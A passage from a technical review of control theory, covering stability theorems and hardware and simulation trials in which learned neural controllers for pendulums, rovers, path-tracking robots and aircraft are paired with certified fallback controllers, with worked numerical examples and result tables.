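It also fails if staying within limits uses up energy. A drone that hovers whenever its policy misbehaves stays clear of the walls only until its battery runs out. If battery charge is a state variable and the drone must keep enough to land, hovering has no recovery region, because it drains the battery in every state.

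An unfinished task can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a traffic lane and can't decide how to pass an obstacle keeps its distance from everything ahead, but another driver may hit it from behind. An engineer can turn such concerns into limits by adding the number of force reversals, the battery charge or the elapsed time to the state, but must then prove that the fallback respects the new limits. This may require a fallback that lands the drone or pulls the car off the road.

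## 2002 to 2026: stability theorems for a learned policy with a fallback

Recovery regions and safety filters can keep a machine within its limits even if nobody knows how its task policy works, but they don't bring the machine to rest. Several theorems published since 2002 guarantee that a machine with a learned controller settles, or at least stays near its equilibrium on average. Each of them restricts the learned controller, for example by limiting its choices, the states in which it may act, or how often it may act.

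### A learner that chooses among safe controllers

The earliest of these methods needs no fallback. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let a learning program choose at every step among several controllers that all lower the same function L of the state. The program's choices form a switching signal, and L is a common Lyapunov function.

Suppose L is positive outside a goal set, and every available controller either brings the state into that set or lowers L by at least Δ per step. From a state where L is 10, the machine reaches the goal set within 10/Δ steps, rounded up, because L would otherwise fall to zero or below outside the set. Until then, L never exceeds its starting value, so the machine stays in a known region. This holds however the program chooses among the controllers, even if it is untrained, badly trained, or making random choices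 in order to learn.

Perkins and Barto tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing from hanging to upright. The motor's maximum torque is less than a quarter of what it would need to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The energy is scaled to be 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Once the energy is exactly 2, the pendulum rises upright with the motor off, so L can be 2 minus the energy.

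A push in the direction of motion adds energy, and a push against the motion removes it. The two safe controllers always push in the direction of motion, one of them at half strength. Perkins and Barto compared a program that could use only these two controllers with three less restricted programs. After each learning trial, they ran a test trial without random choices.

| Controllers available to the program | First 10 test trials that reached the goal | Average time to the goal in the last 1,000 test trials |
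|---|---|---|
| The two safe controllers | 100% | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant pushes left and right | 96.0% | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 18.7 s |

With the guarantee, the pendulum was up to 12 percent slower at the end of training. A pendulum gains little energy while it is turning around, because it is barely moving. The quickest strategy is to brake hard and turn it around early, but the constraint rules this out because braking briefly lowers the energy. Another reason for the gap is that only the fourth program could keep the motor on after the energy had reached 2.

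In return, the first program reached the goal in every trial and never took longer than 35.2 seconds. Each of the other three failed to reach the goal within 900 steps in some test trials. The first program also improved on the strategy of always using the stronger safe controller, which takes 24.8 seconds.

A second theorem covers programs that only sometimes choose a safe controller. If L has an upper limit and there is always some minimum chance that the next step lowers it by Δ, the machine reaches the goal with probability 1. The theorem applied to the second program during training, because a tenth of its choices were random and half of those were safe. But the guaranteed speed is very low. If the goal is five such steps away, the proof relies on five safe choices in a row, whose guaranteed probability is only about one in three million. In practice, the longest training trial took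 80.9 seconds.

For many machines, the difficulty is finding L and enough controllers that lower it. A neural network could replace the learning program, but it would choose among these controllers instead of commanding the motor freely.

### Blending two controllers

Instead of switching, an engineer might blend the commands of the task policy and the fallback:

u = w × (policy's command) + (1 − w) × (fallback's command),

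with a weight w between 0 and 1. This avoids sudden jumps in the force, but the blend can be unstable even if both controllers are stabilizing.

In the two-step example, an equal blend of the gains [0 3; 0 0] and [0 0; 3 0] makes the state grow 1.5-fold per step. With weights w and 1 − w, the blend has eigenvalues ±3√(w(1 − w)), so it is stable only if one controller has more than about 87 percent of the weight. If the 3s are replaced by 1,000s, the threshold rises to about 99.9999 percent.

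The set of stabilizing linear gains is not convex. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove a strong version of this for plants with at least two state variables and an independent command for each. They state that for any linear controller and any weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second, stabilizing controller that makes the blend of the two unstable.

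Extending the example shows why. Suppose the first closed loop moves a state v to a state z in a new direction. The second controller can send z to a large multiple of v and every other direction to zero, so by itself it brings every state to zero in two steps. The blend sends v partly to z and z to a large multiple of v, so the state grows.

The argument fails if the first closed loop multiplies every state by the same number c. If |c| < 1, every blend with a stabilizing controller is stable, because an eigenvalue μ of the second loop becomes wμ + (1 − w)c in the blend. The theorem as stated excludes only c = 0, but it needs to exclude every c with |c| < 1.

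Blending is safer on simple machines such as the cart, where any blend of two spring-and-damper controllers is another spring and damper. With one more state variable, a blend of two stabilizing controllers can be unstable, even with a single motor. For the plant z''' = u, the laws u = −z'' − z' − 0.9z and u = −3z'' − 3z' − 8.5z are both stabilizing by the Routh–Hurwitz test, since 1 × 1 > 0.9 and 3 × 3 > 8.5. Their equal blend, u = −2z'' − 2z' − 4.7z, is unstable because 2 × 2 < 4.7.

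### A weight that only falls

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by gradually removing the policy from the blend. Their plant obeys

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + f(x(k), u(k)),

where A and B are known and f is an unknown nonlinear error that may change over time. The fallback is the optimal linear controller for the plant without f. The policy can be any neural network, and the algorithm only needs to see its commands.

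The weight w starts at 1. At every step, the algorithm calculates a candidate weight online from how well the policy's departures from the fallback have matched the linear model's errors. It then sets w to the smaller of the candidate and the old weight minus a fixed amount α, but never below zero. The weight therefore reaches zero within about 1/α steps, unless the state reaches exactly zero first.

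The theorem says that the state then converges exponentially if f is small enough. Suppose that under the fallback, without f, the state shrinks at least as fast as Cρ^k. If the inputs of f change by some amount, its output may change by at most

(1 − ρ)/(C(1 + ‖K‖))

times that amount, where K is the fallback's gain. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ‖K‖ = 1, this is 2.5 percent. The theorem also assumes that the policy's command differs from the best possible command by at most a fixed multiple of ‖x‖, so the policy must command exactly zero at the equilibrium. A network that doesn't would still end up with zero weight, and the state would still converge, but the theorem's bound on its size would not apply.

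The proof works because the fallback eventually has sole control, so the policy can delay convergence but not prevent it. The state may grow large during the delay. If α is 0.01 and the policy makes the state grow by 10 percent per step, the state can become about 14,000 times as large in the 100 steps before the weight reaches zero. The weight also never rises again, so the policy can't help with a later disturbance, even one it could handle well.

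A second theorem bounds the total cost relative to that of the best possible controller, provided the policy is close to optimal. In a test on electric-vehicle charging, Li and colleagues trained a policy on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and used it afterwards, when charging habits had changed. The policy alone averaged a reward of 1,540, and the blend averaged 1,951.

### The fallback for a fixed number of steps

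A machine that runs indefinitely in a noisy environment needs a rule that lets the policy return. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, give one for the plant

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k),

where w(k) is now random Gaussian noise and A and B are unknown. There is a learned law u = K_L x, which may be destabilizing, and a fallback u = K_F x, which is known to be stabilizing. The rule has two parameters, a threshold M and a number of steps t:

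- When ‖x‖ reaches M, the fallback takes over for t steps.
- After that, the learned law acts whenever ‖x‖ is below M.

Lu and Mo measure performance by the long-run average of x'Qx + u'Ru, which penalizes large states and large commands. The rule keeps this cost finite for every learned gain K_L, even a destabilizing one, for which the cost would otherwise be infinite.

To see why, take a quadratic Lyapunov function V = x'Px of the fallback, which shrinks by at least a factor r < 1 at each fallback step, apart from noise. If the fallback acts, the expected next value of V is at most rV + η, where η is the average contribution of the noise. If the learned law acts, ‖x‖ is below M, so the next state is at most aM in size before the noise, where a is the most that either closed loop can stretch a state in one step. V is then at most a²M²‖P‖ + η on average. In both cases,

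E V(k+1) ≤ r E V(k) + a²M²‖P‖ + η,

where E denotes the expected value. Starting from zero, the expected value of V therefore never exceeds

(a²M²‖P‖ + η)/(1 − r),

and the cost is at most a fixed multiple of this bound.

For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the fallback multiplies it by 0.9 at each step, the learned law doubles it, M is 10 and the noise has variance 1. The bound on the average of x² is 401/0.19, or about 2,110, so the typical size of x is bounded by about 46. The actual state is typically smaller, since the learned law can take it to at most 20 before the fallback acts.

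This bound grows with a, so a very bad learned gain can still make the cost very large. A second paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (Lu and Mo, 2022), changes the trigger so that the fallback takes over when the two controllers' commands differ by M or more. The plant then always behaves as if the fallback were in control with an added input smaller than M, so the bound no longer depends on the learned gain. In the example, a learned law that multiplies the state by 100 can act only while the state is below about 0.1, and cannot drive it beyond about 10.

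Neither bound depends on t, and both hold even for t = 1. The waiting time matters for determining how much performance the rule gives up when the learned law is stabilizing.

### Why the fallback should stay for many steps

Two stabilizing gains may have no common quadratic Lyapunov function. But if the fallback always acts for t steps in a row, one can treat those steps as a single mode with the matrix (A + BK_F)^t, which approaches zero as t grows because the fallback is stabilizing. Any quadratic Lyapunov function of the learned mode therefore also decreases over the block of t fallback steps when t is large enough, which makes it common to both modes. Finding a large enough t requires knowing A and B.

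As in the earlier argument about dwell times, only the fallback has to wait.

Lu and Mo illustrate the rule with the plant A = [0.8 1; 0 0.8] and B = [0; 1]. It is stable with the motor off, so they use K_F = 0 as the fallback. A program estimates A and B from the data and recalculates the learned gain at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With M = 10 and the same noise in every run, the results of one representative trial were:

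| Rule | Motion |
|---|---|
| No switching | The state grows exponentially |
| t = 1 | The state oscillates around the threshold |
| t = 30 | The state settles after one turn by the fallback |

One step is too short because, with the motor off, the matrix A can make the state grow by 44 percent in the first step and reach 2.1 times its original size after four. The state is guaranteed to be smaller than at the start only after 13 steps. After 30 steps, it is at most 4.6 percent of its original size.

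The long wait also gave the program time to find a better gain, without which the state would not have settled. In the one-variable example, 30 fallback steps reduce a state between 10 and 20 to less than 1. A learned law that keeps doubling the state then returns it to the threshold in four or five steps. A larger t makes such excursions rarer but cannot end them.

### The price of the threshold

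If the learned law is stabilizing, only unusually strong noise triggers the fallback. For Gaussian noise, the probability of this falls very quickly as M rises. Lu and Mo prove that, for a large enough M and t, the rule raises the average cost by at most a constant times

t^(1/4) e^(−cM²),

where c > 0 depends on the plant and the controllers. If the exponential factor is 0.1 for some M, doubling M reduces it to 0.0001. But doubling M also makes the main term of the safety bound four times as large. If the noise has more frequent extremes than Gaussian noise, their second paper guarantees only that the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/M.

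Since c is usually unknown, Lu and Mo suggest increasing M and t in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If the learned gain approaches the optimal one, the extra cost falls faster than any power of the number of steps. They tested this on a simplified model of a chemical plant with eight state variables and four inputs. The cost was finite even at the start, when the learned gain was destabilizing, and the extra cost later fell toward zero.

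These results are about averages. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will eventually carry the state past any fixed boundary, whichever controller is active. A machine near a wall also needs a recovery region and a known limit on the disturbances.

### Dwell times computed from data

The formulas for a safe dwell time in the earlier sections require a model of every mode. The algorithm in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, from June 2026, instead estimates dwell times from measurements, for a plant with several linear modes whose matrices are all unknown. An outside agent sets the order of the modes and reveals only the next one, while the algorithm determines when to switch and which gain to use in each mode. The paper compares this to a physician who must decide how long to continue one treatment before starting the next.

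The safety requirement limits the state at consecutive switches. The expected value of ‖x‖² at one switch may be at most a chosen fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. Suppose that a mode's closed loop satisfies

‖(A + BK)^τ‖ ≤ κ(1 − γ)^τ

for every number of steps τ, where κ limits the growth and γ sets the rate of decay. To halve ‖x‖² between switches, apart from noise, it is enough to wait until κ²(1 − γ)^(2τ) is at most 0.5. If the early data guarantee only κ = 3 and γ = 0.1, the wait is 14 steps. If later data establish κ = 2 and γ = 0.2, five steps are enough.

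The algorithm surrounds its estimates of A and B with a region that contains the true values with high probability, and it uses this region to compute the gain and the dwell time together. The paper limits the *regret*, the extra cost compared with an algorithm that knows every mode from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows at most like

m^(1/4) n^(3/4) + b,

where m is the number of modes, n is the number of switches, and b counts the "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more expensive. The first term grows more slowly than n, so 10,000 times as many switches reduce its share per switch to a tenth. If malignant switches remain a fixed proportion of all switches, however, the bound does not show that the regret per switch approaches zero.

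The method only partly solves the problem for a task policy with a fallback. Its controllers are linear, and it can delay any switch until the estimated dwell time has passed, but a decision module must be able to switch to the fallback immediately.

### Acting only when a critic improves

Malaniya's policy wrapper covers neural policies and nonlinear plants, including plants with random behavior. Many training methods produce a second network along with the policy, called a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. The wrapper stores a value of the critic and compares it with the current one at every step:

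- If the critic has risen by at least ν above the stored value, the policy acts, and the current value becomes the stored one.
- Otherwise the policy acts only by chance, with a probability that fades over time, for example from 1 by a constant factor at each step.
- In all other cases, and whenever the machine is in the goal set, the fallback acts.

The negative of the critic works like a Lyapunov function, in that the policy normally acts only when this function has fallen to a new low. If the fallback brings the machine to the goal from every state, the theorem guarantees that the combined controller reaches the goal with at least the same probability.

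The proof needs only that the critic has an upper limit, which one can enforce by capping its output. The stored value rises by at least ν each time, so it can rise only a limited number of times. The random turns also end eventually, because the sum of their probabilities is finite. Therefore, as Malaniya showed in the 2025 version of the paper, with probability 1 only the fallback acts after some finite time. The proof uses the critic only to limit how many times the stored value can rise, so the guarantee of eventually reaching the goal would hold for any function of the state with an upper limit, even a meaningless one, although a good critic matters for performance.

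The counter can allow so many policy actions that it has no effect in practice. In the pendulum simulations, the critic's upper limit was 0 and ν was about 0.0155. If the first stored value is −100, the policy can act more than 6,000 times, but each run lasted only 200 steps.

The table shows results for the pendulum, with 100 runs per entry. A reward closer to zero is better. The percentages in the first column are the lower limits that the chance rule sets on the policy's average share of steps outside the goal set.

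| Controller | Well-trained policy: runs that ended at the goal | Reward | Poorly trained policy: runs that ended at the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100% | −373 | 100% | −373 |
| Wrapper, no random turns | 100% | −215 | 100% | −372 |
| Wrapper, 50% | 100% | −220 | 72% | −675 |
| Wrapper, 95% | 84% | −306 | 2% | −1,051 |
| Policy alone | 77% | −341 | 0% | −1,096 |

With a well-trained policy and no random turns, the wrapper did better than either controller alone, although the fallback acted in 88 percent of steps. With a poorly trained policy and the 95 percent setting, only 2 percent of runs ended at the goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no deadline for reaching the goal. At that setting, the chance rule alone would give the policy about 1,900 steps before fading out, nearly ten times the length of a run.

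A machine can also reach its goal but perform poorly along the way. In another simulation, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained policy and no random turns, the vehicle always reached the opening under the wrapper, but its average reward was −1,148, compared with −660 under the fallback alone.

### A critic that changes as the machine moves

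Another method from the same research group needs no fallback but requires an exact model of the plant. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) uses a critic V(x, θ) that is positive away from the equilibrium for every allowed value of its parameters θ. The controller uses V to choose its command. V changes as the state x changes and as the method adjusts θ. At each instant, the method searches for an adjustment to θ that makes V fall at a required rate, even if the motion of the state alone would raise it.

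Changing the measure this way is valid because θ must stay within a bounded set, where V is always at least a fixed function of the distance from the equilibrium. The state must therefore approach the equilibrium as V falls to zero. The theorem holds only as long as a suitable adjustment exists.

Osinenko gives a simple example in which none does. Let the plant be x' = x + u, with V = θx², u = −2θx and θ between 0.1 and 1. The rate of change of V is

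(2θ − 4θ²)x² + θ'x².

At θ = 0.75 the first term is −0.75x², so V falls without any adjustment. At θ = 0.1 the first term is +0.16x², so V can fall only if θ decreases, but θ is already at its lower limit. The method can therefore get stuck even though the family of critics includes one that would stabilize the plant.

In simulations of a pole on a cart, a critic with 101 adjustable parameters stabilized the pole from all 600 sampled starting states. The model had no friction, measurement noise, motor delay or limits on the cart's position. The method needed less computing time than a controller that repeatedly plans ahead with the same model, but it took longer to settle and moved the cart farther.

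### Which plants and policies the theorems cover

| Result | Plant | Learned part | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto | Linear or nonlinear | Any program that chooses among given controllers | One function that every controller lowers |
| Li and colleagues | Linear with a small nonlinear error | Neural policy that commands zero at the equilibrium | Known linear model |
| Lu and Mo | Linear with noise | Linear gain | Stabilizing fallback |
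| *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* | Several unknown linear modes | Linear gains | Freedom to postpone switches |
| Malaniya | Linear or nonlinear | Neural policy with a critic | Fallback that reaches the goal from every state |
| Osinenko | Known, linear or nonlinear | Adjustable critic | A suitable adjustment at every instant |

Part of Lu and Mo's result extends to neural policies on linear plants. Their first proof uses the learned gain only to bound the next state when ‖x‖ is below M. If the motor's force is limited, such a bound exists for any policy, so the cost stays finite. Their bound on lost performance does not extend to neural policies, because it needs a common quadratic function for the learned mode.

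Extending the result to nonlinear plants is harder, since a fallback that works near the equilibrium may fail at the states where it has to take over. Lu and Mo cite P. Wintz, R. Sanfelice and J. Hespanha, who switch between a certified and an uncertified controller and guarantee stability from every starting state for a broad class of nonlinear plants. Wintz and colleagues do not estimate how much the switching reduces performance.

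The wrapper's requirement that the fallback reach the goal from every state is also demanding, because a fallback rarely can if the machine has walls, end stops or a weak motor. The wrapper doesn't check these limits, and Malaniya states that it doesn't prevent violations of them.

An engineer could fill this gap by combining two of the methods. The decision module would let the policy act only if the predicted next state lies in the fallback's recovery region, and only a limited number of times per task. The first condition keeps the machine within its limits at every tick. After the policy's last turn, the fallback alone controls the machine, inside a region where its Lyapunov function decreases, so the state converges. The argument works for nonlinear plants and any neural policy if the model is accurate enough. But it guarantees convergence only to the fallback's own equilibrium, so if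 the task ends anywhere else, the policy must finish it before its turns run out.

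## 2019 to 2026: trials of learned controllers with fallbacks

The proofs for a fallback controller apply to a model of the machine. Trials with neural networks, in simulation and on hardware, show how often a fallback has to act and whether it still works when the model is partly wrong.

### Simulations with retraining

*Neural Simplex Architecture* was an early attempt to let a network regain control after a fallback controller had taken over. In one of its simulations, a small rover had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. A network trained for five million steps controlled the rover. The fallback took over when the network's next command would have left the rover unable to stop at least 20 centimeters from an obstacle. It then braked to a stop, turned to a random safe heading and drove that way. The network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 81 centimeters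 away, a distance that ruled out another takeover for the next 0.4 seconds.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in those runs. The count does not measure how often control alternated within a run.

While the fallback was in control, a program retrained the network by simulating what the network's commands would have done and penalizing the unsafe ones. Tested alone from the same 1,000 starting positions, the original network proposed an unsafe command in 100 runs and the retrained one in 8. The original reached the target in 865 runs and the retrained one in 970.

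Another simulation tested an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a patient with diabetes. Its fallback turned the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received. The network was deliberately undertrained, and it regained control when a simulation predicted that the fallback would not take over again within 10 steps. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

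Retraining changes the task policy's mode, so a stability proof for a fixed pair of modes would no longer apply after the first takeover. The invariance proof still applies because it does not depend on the policy.

The way a network is trained also affects how often it needs the fallback. In tests with a simulated pendulum, networks trained on the fallback's command whenever their own was unsafe later proposed unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on their own unsafe commands, with a penalty, proposed none. The first group probably did worse because its training never included penalties for unsafe commands. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless prefers the fallback's commands for retraining, because they require no simulation. It does keep the samples from the network's original training,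 and new samples replace them only gradually.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats sudden transitions between the controllers as a key problem and blends their commands instead of switching between them, but the blend needs its own stability proof.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested two networks on real machines. The network for their Furuta pendulum had 769 adjustable parameters and was trained entirely in simulation. It had to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds, and the fallback could also take over if a command was late. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds. In the run they show, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum toward instability. The fallback took over, brought the pendulum close to equilibrium and returned control to the network.

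A rover drove along a 20-meter course through corridors. Its network converted three distances from a laser scanner into a speed and a turning rate. The fallback could slow or stop the rover but not steer it. Near a wall or obstacle, it limited the speed to 1.5 meters per second, then to 1, and closer still it stopped the rover until a person re-enabled the network. Because of this manual reset, stops could not cause rapid switching.

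When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond control period. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The rover finished the course without an emergency stop, but it weaved between the walls and repeatedly triggered the speed limits. The researchers think the network caused the weaving because it had never trained at such speeds.

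They warn that alternating between two controllers can cause instability. But they report only sample runs, without saying how many they ran, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate.

### A fixed wait of 12 seconds

The path-tracking robot that Jäger and colleagues presented in 2025 has to stay within a meter of its path. Its fallback drives at up to 0.5 meters per second and steers toward a point on the path one meter ahead. After each takeover, the fallback keeps control for a fixed time. To choose that time, the researchers simulated the fallback almost 1.2 million times from different starting states and on random paths. The slowest recovery from a state in the recovery region took 12.45 seconds, so they made the fallback keep control for at least that long.

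Two policies were trained on recorded runs of conventional controllers, and training was stopped early for one of them so that it would make mistakes. The table shows the results of 30 simulated runs per controller on a track with square corners.

| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.54 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.38 | 0.730 |
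| Fully trained policy with fallback | 0.71 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.75 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained policy with fallback | 0.94 | 0.500 |

The fallback kept both policies within the limit, but the robot then drove hardly faster than it did under the fallback alone. It covers about 6 meters during a 12.45-second wait, and the track's straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 meters long, so a takeover at one corner lasts most of the way to the next. Jäger and colleagues suggest that an average dwell time could shorten the waits, but leave this to future work. On a gently curved track, the fully trained policy was as fast with the fallback as without it.

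The 0.94-meter deviation is also larger than the analysis predicted. The simulations that defined the recovery region used random paths, and in them the fallback never let the robot stray more than 0.68 meters. Those paths did not cover the worst cases that the track's sharp corners create, so the robot stayed within its limit only because the region had a large safety margin. The researchers also ran the undertrained policy on a real robot and published a video, but no measurements.

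### Two fallbacks on one robot

In a second study, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a threshold on a Lyapunov function and gave the decision module two fallbacks. The slow one drives at up to 1 meter per second, compared with 1.5 for the fast one, and has the larger recovery region. During a recovery, the module can switch from the slow one to the fast one, but not back. In most tests the task policy was a conventional controller, and the researchers injected faults, for example by reversing its steering.

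They first ran 1,000 simulations for each of four settings, using the same equations as the recovery regions. In each run, they reversed the steering for three seconds and had the module predict one control period of 50 milliseconds ahead. The largest deviation in each setting was between 0.96 and 0.98 meters, just within the one-meter limit. With both fallbacks available, the policy could stray 0.44 meters on average before a takeover, compared with 0.41 meters with only the slow fallback and 0.39 with only the fast one.

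The next tests used Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, and included wheel slip, sensor noise and position updates only once a second. The robot followed a circle with a radius of 5 meters, with 10 runs per setting. Predicting one period ahead now led to deviations of up to 3.3 meters. Predicting two or five periods ahead also broke the limit with either fallback. With 10 periods the deviation never exceeded 0.81 meters, and with 15 it stayed below 0.48 meters.

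A longer prediction makes the fallback take over earlier. This helps because the equations behind the recovery regions leave out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration, so a real robot travels farther than they predict before the fallback's commands take effect. But the researchers found the ten-period horizon by trial, so it is an unproven safety margin.

They also varied the hysteresis ratio α, which sets how far the Lyapunov function must fall before the policy regains control. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 made no systematic difference. At ten periods, the average deviation during recoveries changed by at most 0.07 meters. Hysteresis may still be necessary, because even α = 1 usually leaves a gap between the two thresholds. The fallback takes over at the edge of a large region and returns control inside a smaller ellipse. The test also measured deviations instead of counting switches,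 so it provides little evidence about chattering.

On the real robot, the researchers used circles with radii of about 5, 2 and 1.1 meters. The table combines the results for all three. Each entry gives the number of takeovers in which the robot broke the limit, the total number of takeovers, and the largest deviation.

| Periods predicted | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
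| 1 | 10 of 16, 11.4 m | 9 of 20, 9.5 m | 8 of 12, 10.8 m |
| 5 | 13 of 24, 1.7 m | 14 of 18, 2.3 m | 9 of 16, 2.0 m |
| 10 | 0 of 41, 0.94 m | 0 of 45, 0.94 m | 3 of 43, 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0 of 25, 0.57 m | 0 of 21, 0.68 m | 0 of 24, 0.58 m |

At ten periods, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but switching between them did not. Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to switching directly to the fast fallback during a recovery.

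The violations probably occurred because the fast fallback took over in states from which it could recover in the model but not on the real robot. The instability of Branicky's two modes looks similar but is probably not the cause, because each recovery contains at most one switch between the fallbacks, so growth cannot build up over repeated switches. The same pair also caused no violations in 2,000 simulated runs with a matched model.

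The difference could also be partly due to chance. If switching had no effect, the probability that all three violations would fall among the 43 of 129 takeovers with both fallbacks would be 3.5 percent. This calculation treats the takeovers as independent, although many happened during the same drive.

Only the last three runs used a learned policy, a network that imitated recorded manual driving. The robot followed an urban route with both fallbacks available and a prediction length of 12 periods, which the circle tests had not covered. The largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 meters. Jumps in the path data caused takeovers at the start and end of the route. Apart from those, the fallbacks took over three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds each time. These runs do not show whether the network would have exceeded the limit without the fallbacks.

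### Does the Lyapunov function make waiting unnecessary?

Jäger and colleagues conclude that no dwell time is needed because V, the function that defines the ellipse, is a common Lyapunov function inside it. But V is common only to the modes of a single fallback at different path curvatures, and it need not decrease under the task policy.

The reversed steering in their own tests shows why this matters. Let e be the robot's distance from a straight path in meters and θ its heading error in radians. For small errors, a fallback that drives at 1 meter per second toward a point one meter ahead obeys approximately

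e' = θ and θ' = −2e − 2θ.

The Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity matrix gives V = 1.25e² + 0.5eθ + 0.375θ², which falls at the rate e² + θ². Reversing the steering changes the second equation to θ' = 2e + 2θ, and V then changes at the rate

e² + 5eθ + 2θ².

If the robot is 10 centimeters from the path and parallel to it, V falls at 0.01 per second under the fallback and rises at the same rate under the faulty policy. No common Lyapunov function exists, because the faulty mode is unstable by itself, with an eigenvalue of about 2.7.

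V still supports invariance, so the takeover test keeps the robot within its limit. But if the steering stayed reversed, the robot would never settle, because it would leave the path again each time the policy regained control. The simulations with the matched model could not show this because the fault ended after three seconds, and the policy was then a sound controller again.

The threshold on V also does not guarantee a minimum time between switches. In one hardware run, the fallback took over for a single control period because the estimated curvature jumped when the navigation software replanned the path. A change in curvature can shrink the recovery region while V is already below the return threshold, so the next check returns control to the learned controller. If the curvature estimate keeps fluctuating, the controllers could chatter even though the robot hardly leaves the path.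 The researchers reduce this risk by estimating the curvature from more points along the path, but the estimate can then miss sharp changes.

The claim could be true if the decision module accepted the policy's commands only when they were predicted to lower V by at least a fixed percentage. If the predictions were accurate, V would decrease under both controllers, as in Perkins and Barto's method, and the robot would converge without any dwell time. But the policy could no longer make maneuvers that temporarily raise V, such as swerving around a pedestrian.

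### How much a few dozen takeovers prove

The largest machine in these trials weighed 6,000 kilograms. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) reports 24 trials on this robot. The system made a decision every 50 milliseconds and completed eight returns from recovery to the learned policy. Even if no return failed, eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 percent at 95 percent confidence.

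In the path-tracking study, the 70 takeovers without a violation at 15 periods would lower this upper limit to about 4 percent if the takeovers were independent. Showing that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 leads to a violation would require about 3,000 takeovers without one. Such a rate would also apply only to the kind of fault the researchers injected. A network in traffic may make different mistakes, and may make them most often in the situations hardest for the fallback.

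The plants are also simple. The path-tracking model has two state variables and the pendulum has four. The simulated rover has 32 distance sensors, but its fallback needs only the speed and the smallest distance to determine whether it can stop in time. Zheng and colleagues, who propose a Simplex layer for robots with large pretrained models, point out that perception errors carry over into such a robot's description of the world. A decision module could then check the wrong state against a correct recovery region.

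Most of these trials also record whether the machine broke a limit, which is a poor measure of instability caused by switching. If the takeover test works, the fallback controller takes over before growing swings reach the limit, so the remaining symptom would be frequent takeovers. To detect it, researchers would have to leave a fault in place and count the switches per hour.

### Aircraft and the search for oscillation

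Some aircraft already have an automatic fallback that takes over from a human pilot to pull out of a dive toward the ground. For learned components, Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which a network estimates the runway centerline's position from camera images. Conventional monitors have to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily. The presentation also raises the question of whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network.

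*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test with a neural controller. It notes that designs without a latch to keep the backup in control can switch frequently between the two controllers. The project chose a safety filter partly because a filter intervenes more smoothly than a switch. But the filters on Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone chattered when they predicted only one step ahead.

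It is hard to find a confirmed case of a flying or deployed machine that oscillated because control kept alternating between a learned controller and its fallback. The chattering drone had a conventional controller and a filter, and the rover's weaving probably came from its network rather than from switching. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because the trials with learned policies were short and an operator who logs only limit violations would not notice the oscillation.
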